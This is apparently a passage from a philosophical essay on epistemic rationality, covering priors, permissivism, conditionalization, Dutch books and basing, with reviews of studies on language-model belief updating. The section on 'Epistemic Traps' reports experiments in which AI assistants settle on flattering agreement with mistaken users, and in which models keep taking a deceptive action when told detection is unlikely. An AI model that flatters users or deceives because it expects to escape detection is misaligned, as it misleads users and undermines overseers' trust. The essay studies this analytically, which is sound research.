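H is greatest when the credences are spread evenly, so someone who knows only that one of three labels is correct should have a credence of one third in each. But the principle works badly for learning from experience. If the possibilities are all the sequences of wet and dry days, and the only constraints are the 100 recorded days, entropy is highest when all continuations are equally probable. The credence in rain on day 101 is then 0.5, whatever the barometer does and whatever the record contains. Adding the constraint that the old frequencies will continue would fix this, but the steady and reversal models disagree about whether they will.

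In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) gives an example in which maximum entropy is right in one case and absurd in another. He imagines an experiment in which people who don't know that all Roman Catholic priests are male look at photographs of priests. They learn that there are about 400,000 priests. Every photograph shows a man, and after each one they give their credence that every priest is male.

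In his model A, the person starts with a credence p that all priests are male and the same credence that none are, and spreads the rest evenly over the fractions in between. After k photographs, the credence that all priests are male is very nearly

(k + 1)p / (1 + (k − 1)p)

If p is 0.1, this is 0.33 after three photographs and 0.60 after eleven. In model B, each priest is male or female with probability one half, independently of the others. One priest's sex is no evidence about another's, so after eleven photographs the credence that all the priests are male is still only 2^(−399,989). Both models obey the axioms of probability, and maximum entropy selects model B.

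The first few photographs do little to distinguish the models. Three men in a row have a probability of 0.30 under model A and 0.125 under model B. But model B seems plainly unreasonable for priests, because someone who used it would learn almost nothing from thousands of photographs. If the claim is instead that every baby born in Brazil last year was male, model B is about right and model A is absurd. Davis thinks using either model in the wrong case would be far more irrational than the mistake about Linda, even though that mistake breaks the axioms and neither model does.

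This should not be surprising, since the axioms put few limits on learning. Davis considers six pieces of evidence that bear on a claim. Someone might have any of 64 combinations of them, including none, and the axioms allow any credence in the claim for each combination.

A person could combine the two models, giving each a prior of 0.5, and update on the photographs. Ten men in a row are about 177 times more probable under model A, so model A would soon have most of the probability. But ten photographs of baby boys would favor model A just as strongly, and nobody should conclude from them that Brazil probably had no baby girls. Combining the models therefore requires different priors for priests and babies, which have to come from what the person already knows about the world. Davis also finds it odd that the less people know, the more complicated their combined model would have to be.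 He suspects that theorists first decide which answers are sensible and then design a probability model to produce them. If so, we need a standard of reasonableness before we can choose a prior, and we can't use the prior to explain where that standard came from.

### Explanations and background knowledge

The steady model may also be better because it fits a good explanation. Falling pressure often means air is rising and forming clouds, and nothing in this explanation would change on day 101. The reversal model leaves the change unexplained. Quine listed simplicity, familiarity, scope and fruitfulness among the virtues that guide people's choices between theories, along with a preference for changing as few beliefs as possible.

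Quine described these virtues as pragmatic, which makes it unclear why they should be a sign of truth. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, treats them as values and argues that choices between theories with equal empirical support reveal which values scientists hold. These virtues can mislead. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit and named it Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

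Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, objects that the usual arguments for underdetermination rely on an "impoverished account of induction". Evidence can support one theory better than another that fits the data equally well, whereas many theories would always be tied if fit were all that mattered. This is a good reason to doubt that every scientific theory has a serious rival. People would also judge the weather models this way in practice, because they know much more than the 100 days contain. If a technician were due to replace the barometer on day 101 with one whose dial runs backwards, the reversal model would be the sensible choice.

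Background knowledge alone can't settle the choice between rival models, because it came from earlier evidence that also fit rival models, such as one in which the usual law of air pressure holds until day 101 and then changes. At some point a believer must favor one way of extending the observed pattern over another without evidence for doing so.

### Whether evidence permits more than one response

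The second requirement calls for support by the evidence, so a defender of the two-part definition can say that the reversal model fails it and is not a counterexample. This reply seems right, but the two models have equal likelihoods, so support must depend on something besides likelihood. The definition still has two parts, but the second now includes whatever makes some priors better than others.

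In "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005), Roger White defends uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to each claim rational. Permissivists disagree, and think that it sometimes allows several. White imagines that the evidence in a trial permits both believing and disbelieving that the defendant is guilty. If so, a juror who weighs the evidence carefully seems no more likely to reach the truth than one who takes a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. But forming a belief by taking a pill is clearly irrational, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

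In "Permission to Believe" (2014), Miriam Schoenfield replies that people have different standards for assessing evidence, and that each person reasonably regards their own as a good guide to the truth. From the juror's point of view, following their own standards is better than taking the pill, even if another juror could rationally have different ones. White's supporters can ask why the juror should trust their standards after learning that other standards are equally rational. Schoenfield's reply is therefore more convincing when jurors' standards differ slightly than when they lead to opposite verdicts.

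The weather record makes a modest permissivism attractive. Rain followed 30 of the 40 falls, which suggests a credence of 0.75. Someone who started by treating every possible frequency of rain after a fall as equally likely would arrive at 31/42, or about 0.74. Uniqueness implies that at most one of these credences is rational. That is hard to believe, although White could say that one is rational and we can't tell which.

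A moderate permissivist can accept both 0.74 and 0.75 while rejecting the reversal model's 0.10. Only an extreme permissivist, who accepts every coherent prior, would accept 0.10 as well. If consistency with observation were judged by likelihood alone, anyone who holds that the two requirements are sufficient would have to accept this extreme view. Supporters of uniqueness and moderate permissivists both need a further limit on priors, and they disagree only about how tight it should be.

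### How far evidence can override priors

Bayesians often reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. This happens with the reversal model once its predictions differ from the steady model's. If the old pattern continues after day 100, each day favors the steady model by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Someone who began at a million to one in favor of the reversal model would reach even odds after about 13 such days, and a million to one against it after about 27.

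David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people give a probability of zero to exactly the same events and update by conditionalization, the rule of adopting the credences they already had given what they have now learned. Each must then be certain that their forecasts will become arbitrarily close. This is an impressive result, but it relies on several conditions:

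- Neither person can rule out anything that the other considers possible. A credence of 0 in the steady model would stay at 0 whatever the weather did.
- The rivals must predict different observations. No number of fossils will bring Gosse and the geologists together about the age of the world, even if they agree about what the next dig will find.
- The evidence must keep coming. The theorem sets no deadline, and for any finite record there are priors that lead to almost any forecast.

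Models that predict a reversal on later and later days are less of a problem than they seem, because a person's credences in them can't add up to more than 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the pattern never reverses and spreads the other 0.5 over possible reversal days, giving day n a credence of 0.5/(n(n + 1)). After 100 days without a reversal, their credence that one is still to come has fallen to about 1%. This drop depends on spreading the credence out, since someone who put the whole 0.5 on day 101 would still have a credence of 0.5 in a reversal the next day.

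### When every available model is wrong

The first condition often fails for artificial systems, because the models they can represent may not include the true one. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a system comes to believe. It assumes that the system settles on the model its observations contradict least, which is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions the system takes.

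In their main example, an AI assistant chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting the user honestly. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The assistant can't represent these as separate facts. It has one number, θ, and assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a fraction π of its replies, it settles on

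θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

and then prefers agreement if θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable replies and 80% of honest ones, so honest replies do better. An assistant that always agrees has θ* = 0.60. It expects 60% approval and gets it, so its model fits everything it observes. But it also believes that honest replies would win only 40% approval, and since it never gives any, nothing corrects this belief. An assistant that started out honest would have θ* = 0.20 and stay honest. An assistant that agrees more than 75% of the time will go on preferring agreement, while one that agrees less often will prefer honesty.

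The assistant that always agrees has coherent credences and a perfect fit with its observations, but its belief about honesty is wrong. Being wrong doesn't make it irrational, as the example of the drinker with the glass of petrol showed. Its fault is that it is confident about honest replies without any evidence about them, only the assumption that approval of honesty and approval of agreement must add up to 1. The belief therefore fails the requirement of support even though it meets the requirement of a high likelihood.

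If the assistant agrees only 90% of the time, it does get evidence about honesty. Users approve of 80% of its honest replies, but the best value of θ, 0.56, predicts only 44% approval. The model now conflicts with the observations, but the assistant keeps it because every other value of θ fits worse overall. The assistant can't discover that all the models are bad by comparing them with one another. It has to test the best one on its own, as in the earlier test of the swapped weather model.

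Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. Each model chose between the two kinds of reply for 50 rounds and could see the last ten results. When users usually approved of honesty and disapproved of agreement, the models were almost always honest. When users usually approved of both, the results varied widely from run to run, and some models got stuck on agreement. This fits the theory, but even an assistant that could represent the truth could get stuck if it tried honesty too rarely to learn that it was better.

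In a second experiment, a deceptive action earned 100 points if it went undetected and lost 100 if it was detected, while an honest action earned 10. Deception has the higher average score only if the probability of detection is below 0.45. Some models received a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) meant to limit their estimate of that probability to between 0 and 0.1. They kept deceiving nearly every time, even as the true probability approached 1. When the true probability is 0.9, the best-fitting estimate within the limit is 0.1, which implies an average gain of 80 points instead of the actual loss of 80. But the limit came from the prompt, so the result is better evidence that models follow instructions about what to assume than that training leaves them with similar limits.

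### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated underdetermination in a trained network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets orbiting their suns under Newton's law of gravitation and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of the planets' positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits it hadn't seen.

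To find out what the model had learned, the researchers looked at how it generalized from a little new data. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method beats another on average if the data could follow any pattern. Every method therefore does well only on some patterns, and the ones it tends to find are its inductive bias, which acts much like a prior. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should learn about forces easily. The researchers trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend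 on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Before the extra training, the transformer predicted only positions, so its lack of information about forces didn't conflict with its observations. The astronomer Johannes Kepler similarly described the planets' orbits as ellipses without knowing why they had that shape. The five formulas are more of a problem because they can't all be the law of gravitation. If they express the beliefs of a single model, those beliefs are inconsistent. But each formula came from a different sample, and the model may never have represented a general law.

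Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the original model's input format, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels. The model had to learn from scratch which labels were neighbors. They trained new models on ordinary coordinates for simplified orbits and varied how many past positions each model could use. With 100 positions, the network's internal activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. Similar networks trained on the same kind of orbits had learned something like Kepler's account in one case and Newton's in the other.

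The model that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because using many positions made it less sensitive to errors. It would be the better model if fit with these orbits were the only test. Liu and colleagues prefer the model that represents forces because they expect it to work in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and didn't test it. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws require only two, so the decisive assumption came from the researchers, not the data. A planet knocked off course by an asteroid would be a good test. Its earlier positions would distort the predictions of a model that fits one ellipse to its whole history, while a model that uses only the last two positions could predict accurately again almost at once.

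## How beliefs should change when evidence arrives

The two requirements apply to a model's beliefs at a single moment, so neither directly restricts how those beliefs change. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who is pretty sure at breakfast that there are many universes, switches to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics by mid-morning, and prefers the de Broglie–Bohm theory by lunchtime, all without learning anything new. If these theories fit the experiments equally well, Frank's beliefs can be consistent and agree with observation at each moment, but he still seems irrational.

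Requiring support from the evidence prevents some of this jumping. A model can't alternate between the steady and reversal forecasts, because the weather record doesn't support the reversal. But moderate permissivists think the record allows a credence of either 0.74 or 0.75 in rain after a fall. A model that switched between these two every hour would meet both requirements each time. It would also lose money, because someone could sell it a bet on rain for 75 cents, buy the bet back for 74 cents an hour later, and repeat the trade.

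### Conditionalization

The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization. When a believer learns E and nothing else, the new credence in any claim H should equal the old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

Before anyone reads the barometer, the weather model that matches the record has a credence of 0.36 in rain. If the barometer falls, this should become 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and if it doesn't, 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10. Learning that the barometer fell eliminates every possibility in which it didn't. The probabilities of the remaining possibilities increase in proportion until they add up to 1, so among these possibilities rain is still three times as probable as dry weather.

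The average of the two possible new credences, weighted by how likely the model considers each reading, is the credence it already has:

0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36

The martingale property means that a believer can't expect their own credence to go up or down on average. The weather model assigns a higher probability to a decrease than to an increase, but the increase would be larger, so the expected change is zero. Anyone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident on average should already be more confident.

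Now suppose that a model would go to 0.75 after a fall but only to 0.20 without one. The average is

0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.42

so this model expects to become more confident of rain before it has any evidence of rain. The martingale property is easier to satisfy than conditionalization, though. A model that went to 0.60 after a fall and 0.20 without one would also average 0.36, even though its own credences imply that it should go to 0.75 and 0.10.

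### Bets at different times

The philosopher David Lewis defended conditionalization by extending the Dutch book argument to bets at different times. The model that plans to go to 0.20 shows how this works. A bettor can offer it three bets, each at a price the model considers fair at the time:

- Before the reading, the model receives 10 cents and promises to pay a dollar if it rains. If the barometer falls, the bet is off and the model returns the 10 cents.
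- Also before the reading, the model pays 6 cents for a bet that returns 10 cents if the barometer doesn't fall.
- If the barometer doesn't fall, the model pays 20 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains.

If the barometer falls, the model loses the 6 cents. If it doesn't fall, the two one-dollar bets cancel out whether or not it rains. The model has received 10 cents, paid 20 and won 4 on the other bet, so it again loses 6 cents.

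The premises extend those of the ordinary Dutch book argument over time. The first is that a believer's credences set fair prices for bets both before and after the believer learns something. The second is that a series of bets is reasonable to accept if each bet is fair when the bettor offers it. The new mathematical premise is that if a believer plans to do anything other than conditionalize, some series of bets that look fair is certain to lose the believer money. The conclusion is that any such plan is defective.

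Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorem behind this argument assumes that the pieces of evidence someone might learn exclude one another. Without that assumption, people who don't conditionalize can also avoid a guaranteed loss. Suppose you know it rained on exactly one of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and you give each day a credence of one third. A friend who knows the answer will name either Monday or Tuesday as a dry day. Conditionalizing on either "Monday was dry" or "Tuesday was dry" raises your credence in rain on Wednesday to one half, so it is certain to go up whichever day your friend names. These claims don't exclude each other, because both are true if it rained on Wednesday. If you instead conditionalize on "my friend named Monday" or "my friend named Tuesday", which do exclude each other, your credence stays at one third, provided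 your friend picks at random when both days were dry.

A more serious problem is that a similar argument supports Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which has clear counterexamples. The principle requires people to defer to their future credences. Given that your credence in a claim will be n tomorrow, your credence in it should be n today. Hedden imagines someone who is going out drinking and knows that, once drunk, they will overestimate their ability to drive home safely. They shouldn't share that confidence now. Rachael Briggs proposed a test under which the argument for conditionalization succeeds and the one for Reflection fails, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test makes the standard for coherence too strict and gives the wrong result in some cases of self-doubt.

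The drinker is not irrational now for expecting their credence to move in a known direction. So the martingale property should apply only to changes that a believer expects to come from responding well to evidence. The weather model's fault is different because the model has a plan for updating. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states conditionalization as a rule about such plans, which specify the credences to adopt after each possible piece of evidence. The model's present credences already give 0.10 for a day without a fall, so a plan to move to 0.20 conflicts with them. Treating conditionalization as a rule about plans makes the argument more convincing, but the rule then no longer requires anyone to carry out their plan.

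### Whether only the present matters

Hedden thinks that no requirement of rationality directly links a person's beliefs at different times, a view he calls time-slice rationality. If one person sells a bet on rain at 10 cents and another buys it at 20, a bettor who deals with both can make a sure profit, but neither the seller nor the buyer has to be irrational. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other although both would be better off if neither did. He says that anyone who calls a single person irrational for losing money this way over time is merely assuming that the person's earlier and later selves are different from two such people.

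He also argues that conditionalization depends on facts that shouldn't matter. Suppose a machine in New York scans a traveler, destroys her body and creates two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveler. Conditionalization ties a copy's credences to the traveler's only if they are the same person, but surely we don't have to settle that question to work out what the copies should believe about quantum mechanics. A language model can be duplicated without such a machine, because anyone can copy a conversation and continue it in two ways.

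Forgetting is another difficulty for conditionalization. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. You are certain of your route on the way, but once you arrive, you would have the same memories either way, so Hedden thinks your credence that you came by the mountains should drop to 0.5. Conditionalization doesn't allow the drop, because you have learned nothing new about your route.

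Hedden would replace conditionalization with a rule that people should have whatever credences their present evidence supports. The rule explains what is wrong with Frank, since the same evidence can't support each of his theories in turn. It also explains why physicists at a conference can reasonably disagree if they have different evidence. But the rule relies on uniqueness. If uniqueness is true and the credences that evidence supports all come from a single prior, someone whose evidence only grows will change their credences exactly as conditionalization requires, so the two-part definition needs no separate rule about change. If permissivism is true, the definition does need one, because otherwise the model that alternates between 0.74 and 0.75 counts as rational.

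### When evidence gets worse

Someone who learned from a biologist that frogs have three livers may still believe it years later, after forgetting the conversation. The belief still seems rational. A trained language model is in much the same position, since it keeps beliefs from texts it can no longer consult. The frog example doesn't refute Hedden, because if a person usually has good reasons for their beliefs about animals, having the belief is some evidence that it is true.

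In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) uses strange examples to argue that rational people shouldn't always match their beliefs to their present evidence. In one, you spend the week building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat. On Monday you are confident that you aren't a brain in a vat. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. Your evidence now seems to fit being the ordinary person and being the duplicate equally well, so matching your beliefs to it would make your credence that you are the ordinary person about 0.5. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because you have learned nothing that you would have considered relevant on Monday.

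He adds that becoming unsure would also make you doubt whether you ever went to school, so you can foresee that your beliefs will get less accurate. On Monday you would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if you once went to school, and on Saturday you would sell it back for 60 cents. You could also manipulate your own beliefs. Someone worried about a lump in their neck could have 100 duplicates of themselves made with harmless lumps, and then become confident that their own lump was harmless.

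A defender of Hedden's rule might answer that real memories are evidence and the duplicate's false ones are not. To block this reply, Schwarz describes a treasure that is equally likely to be in a red, green or blue chest. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone replaces that memory overnight with a memory of an empty chest. If only real memories count as evidence, by Wednesday your credence in the blue chest should be nearly 1 if the treasure is there and one half if it isn't. The average is

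1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

You started at one third, so your credence is certain to rise no matter where the treasure is, which breaks the martingale property. Schwarz himself advises keeping a credence of one third in each chest, because your Wednesday beliefs can't reflect what you saw.

Another of Schwarz's examples involves no loss of evidence. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads, there will be 99 copies of Pedro and one of you, each in a separate room. After tails, there will be 99 copies of you and one of Pedro. You wake up and notice that you aren't Pedro. If you consider yourself equally likely to be the person in any of the 100 rooms, this observation is 99 times as likely after tails, which cancels the coin's bias and leaves you with a credence of 0.5 in heads. You could have predicted this drop before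 you fell asleep. Schwarz thinks your credence should stay at 0.99.

Schwarz replies to Hedden that minds exist over time, and that conditionalization describes how a state of mind should develop. It doesn't require anyone to look up their old credences and decide to use them. Schwarz asks us to imagine a creature made of one-second pieces of different rational people in random order. Each piece could be perfectly rational, but we wouldn't recognize the whole as an agent. *A Reply to the Synchronist* defends a similar view, that rules like conditionalization govern processes.

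This is a good answer to Hedden's claim that past beliefs can't matter. The duplication examples are less decisive because they depend on disputed assumptions about what evidence shows about one's own location, and Schwarz admits they may have little practical relevance. For ordinary forgetting, the two-part definition could count all the evidence a model has received, including evidence it can no longer recall. That would be a demanding standard for people, and Schwarz accepts that limited thinkers are sometimes right to forget, although he thinks ideal ones never would.

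### Evidence in the prompt

Language models can receive evidence through training, which changes a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to any input), or through text in a prompt, which affects only the answers that follow it. To test whether training updates credences by conditionalization, researchers would have to measure a model's credence in a claim given some evidence, train the model on that evidence, and compare its new credence in the claim with the old conditional one. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examine belief change but do not make this comparison, though some compare models with different amounts or kinds of training.

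Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models respond to a prompt as their own probabilities imply. For example, they measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after a sentence about preferring to read social observers. They also measured how likely the model considered that sentence after each author's name. If c₁ and c₂ are the two authors and x is the sentence, Bayes' theorem requires that

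ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the change in the model's odds, and the right side is the change the evidence justifies. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases in ten categories. The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. The slope is how much the odds changed per unit of justified change, so it should be 1.

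| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

Larger models had higher coefficients, but all of them changed their odds too little. With the best slope, 0.482, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 would multiply them by only about 3, raising a credence of 0.50 to 0.75 instead of 0.91. Random errors in measuring the right side of the equation would also flatten the slope, so the models may not underreact quite this much. The coefficient doesn't reflect underreaction, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still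 score a perfect 1.

All of these models had only been pre-trained, so on Hofweber and colleagues' argument they may have no beliefs to update. The study is better evidence about how coherently they predict text. Imran and colleagues also tested Pythia models at several points during training. The coefficient tended to increase with training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to answer questions and state their confidence. The prompt contained either no evidence, a correct explanation, a version of that explanation with false statements, or an explanation for a different question. These are the results for science questions, with GPT-4o's figures based on 200 questions.

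| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Conflicting | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Irrelevant | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have made no difference, but it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence more than conflicting evidence did. On school math problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931, while its accuracy fell from 0.078 to 0.023.

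This may not be a serious failure, because a model's stated confidence is in whatever answer it gives. If false evidence persuades it to change its answer, it may reasonably be more confident in the new answer than it was in the old one. Conditionalization compares credences in the same claim before and after the evidence, so the researchers would need to ask about a fixed answer each time. The answers without evidence reflect what the models learned in training, and Kim and colleagues suggest that conflicting text confuses models by contradicting this knowledge. That explanation is a guess, because they didn't vary the training.

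### Drift and stability

A model's credence can also change without outside evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, so that each answer could influence the next. The martingale property allows the probabilities to vary with each answer, but their average should stay the same. For Llama, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

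The researchers reduced this drift in two ways. One method started the sequence with a few "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question separately. The other fine-tuned the model so that its probabilities for early answers matched those for later ones. The table gives Llama's results on commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

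| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers with five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, with five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the model's probabilities settled, but its answers were much less accurate than when the researchers asked only once. The instructions for repeating answers may have caused some of this. Adding seeds restored the accuracy but made calibration worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't ensure good calibration. This is expected because a model that always gave the same wrong answer with complete certainty would satisfy the property perfectly.

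The fine-tuning results show that training can change how a model's credences behave within a prompt. But the training target was the model's own later answers, with no information about which answers were correct, so any resulting change in its credences was not a response to evidence about the questions.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked at how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might give equal credence to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes the belief about Norway more fragile. They define a belief's stability as the share of other claims x, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which

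P(belief | x) > t

where t is the model's threshold for belief. They estimated these probabilities with probes on sentences of the form "Given x, P" in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but typical adjustments of 0.015 to 0.062 per probability would have made them so.

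One experiment tested whether stability predicts behavior by pairing beliefs with similar credences and having a simulated user challenge models three times about each belief. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below zero in one, so the evidence for any particular model is often weak.

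These tests don't show whether the models conditionalize. The probes estimate a model's credence in a belief given x, but the user's challenges don't provide x as evidence, so nobody can compare the estimate with the model's credence after learning x. Dies and colleagues also compared models before and after training to follow instructions. The models were usually, but not always, more stable after training, and the comparison doesn't show whether they had received evidence that justified the added stability.

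Dies and colleagues acknowledge that greater stability isn't necessarily more rational. The weather model has a credence of 0.64 that tomorrow will be dry, which counts as a belief if the threshold is 0.5. A fall in the barometer, which is quite possible according to the model, should lower that credence to 0.25. A model that kept the belief in a dry day after the barometer fell would be more stable, but its belief would not fit the evidence.

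## Grounds, reliability and the search for evidence

Suppose two weather models both have a credence of 0.75 in rain after the barometer falls and 0.10 otherwise. The first learned these credences from the 100 days of records. The second got them from a table that someone typed in, which happened to match the records. Because their credences are identical, the models are equally coherent and fit the records equally well, but only the first model's credences are based on evidence.

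One might therefore want a rational model to base its beliefs on its evidence, not just to have beliefs that agree with it. One might also want it to form beliefs in a way that usually leads to the truth, and to look for evidence that it is wrong. All of these are desirable, but some may be requirements of knowledge or good inquiry rather than of epistemic rationality.

### Believing because of the evidence

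The basing relation connects a belief to the reasons for which someone holds it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, uses it to distinguish justified beliefs from merely justifiable ones. Someone whose belief is merely justifiable has good enough reasons for it but doesn't base the belief on them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a disputed example from Keith Lehrer. The evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer thinks his client is innocent of the eighth because he has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards. He then finds a complicated argument that shows his client is innocent of it, and he recognizes that it does. But he wants so badly for the murderer to have been found that the argument alone could never convince him. Lehrer thought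 the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the belief comes solely from the cards, the lawyer neither knows that his client is innocent nor has a justified belief in it. Goldman seems right, because the lawyer would have believed the same thing if the argument had been worthless.

On the most common view, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes it. But causing a belief isn't enough to be its basis. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is so rattled to see Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but isn't his reason for it. Kevin McCain therefore counts only direct causes, so that changing the reason would change the belief without any intermediate steps. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an alternative on which a belief is based on a reason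 if the believer is disposed to revise or abandon it on losing that reason.

Both accounts suggest a test for the weather models. Suppose the observer discovers that 10 of the 30 wet days after a fall were really dry. The corrected record supports a credence of 20/40 = 0.50. After retraining on the corrected record, the model that learns from it will move to 0.50, while the model with the typed table will stay at 0.75. Retraining is necessary because a trained model may no longer have its records, just as someone may forget the biologist who told them about frogs' livers.

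If the model with the typed table never received the records, it already fails the two-part definition, because it has no evidence for its forecasts even though they match the weather. If the records are in its memory but it never uses them, its evidence supports its forecasts, and the definition counts it as rational. This seems too generous, because the model deserves no credit for having the beliefs it should have. Basing concerns only the relation between a believer's evidence and its beliefs, so it is hard to see why it would fall outside epistemic rationality.

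Skeptics might put every language model in the same position as the model with the typed table. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) claim that a language model's output is grounded only when its learned probabilities happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains the output. This overstates the role of chance. Text about the weather tends to match the weather partly because its writers looked outside and corrected their mistakes, so a model that learned from the text doesn't match the facts purely by chance.

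### Correct explanations and successful actions

When asked why it believes something, a model may give a wrong explanation. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested explanations on two technical tasks, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. One task was to speed up ten small programs by changing the instructions to a compiler, which translates source code into machine code. The other was to improve the training of a small image classifier by adjusting settings such as the learning rate. In each round, the model received measurements, stated a hypothesis about the problem, chose a change and received the result.

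| | Speeding up programs | Adjusting training |
|---|---|---|
| What the measurements revealed | Indirect signs of what the hardware was doing | The training error and related quantities directly |
| Changes that improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Explanations that matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |

In one program, the model tried to reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor doesn't find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so the improvement must have had another cause. In the training task, the model correctly blamed a new optimization method for making the training unstable. It then limited the size of each adjustment, but the classifier's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

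Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding requires coherence, grounding and basing. He uses "basing" to mean that correct actions result from correct explanations, rather than to mean the relation between evidence and belief. He argues that the model lacked basing in both tasks, but the results don't establish this. In one task, the model may well have acted on its diagnosis and chosen a remedy that didn't work, since limiting the adjustments is a sensible response to unstable training. In the other, it may have acted on a mistaken explanation and succeeded by luck. To find out, researchers would have to alter the measurements or the explanation and see whether the model's choice changed.

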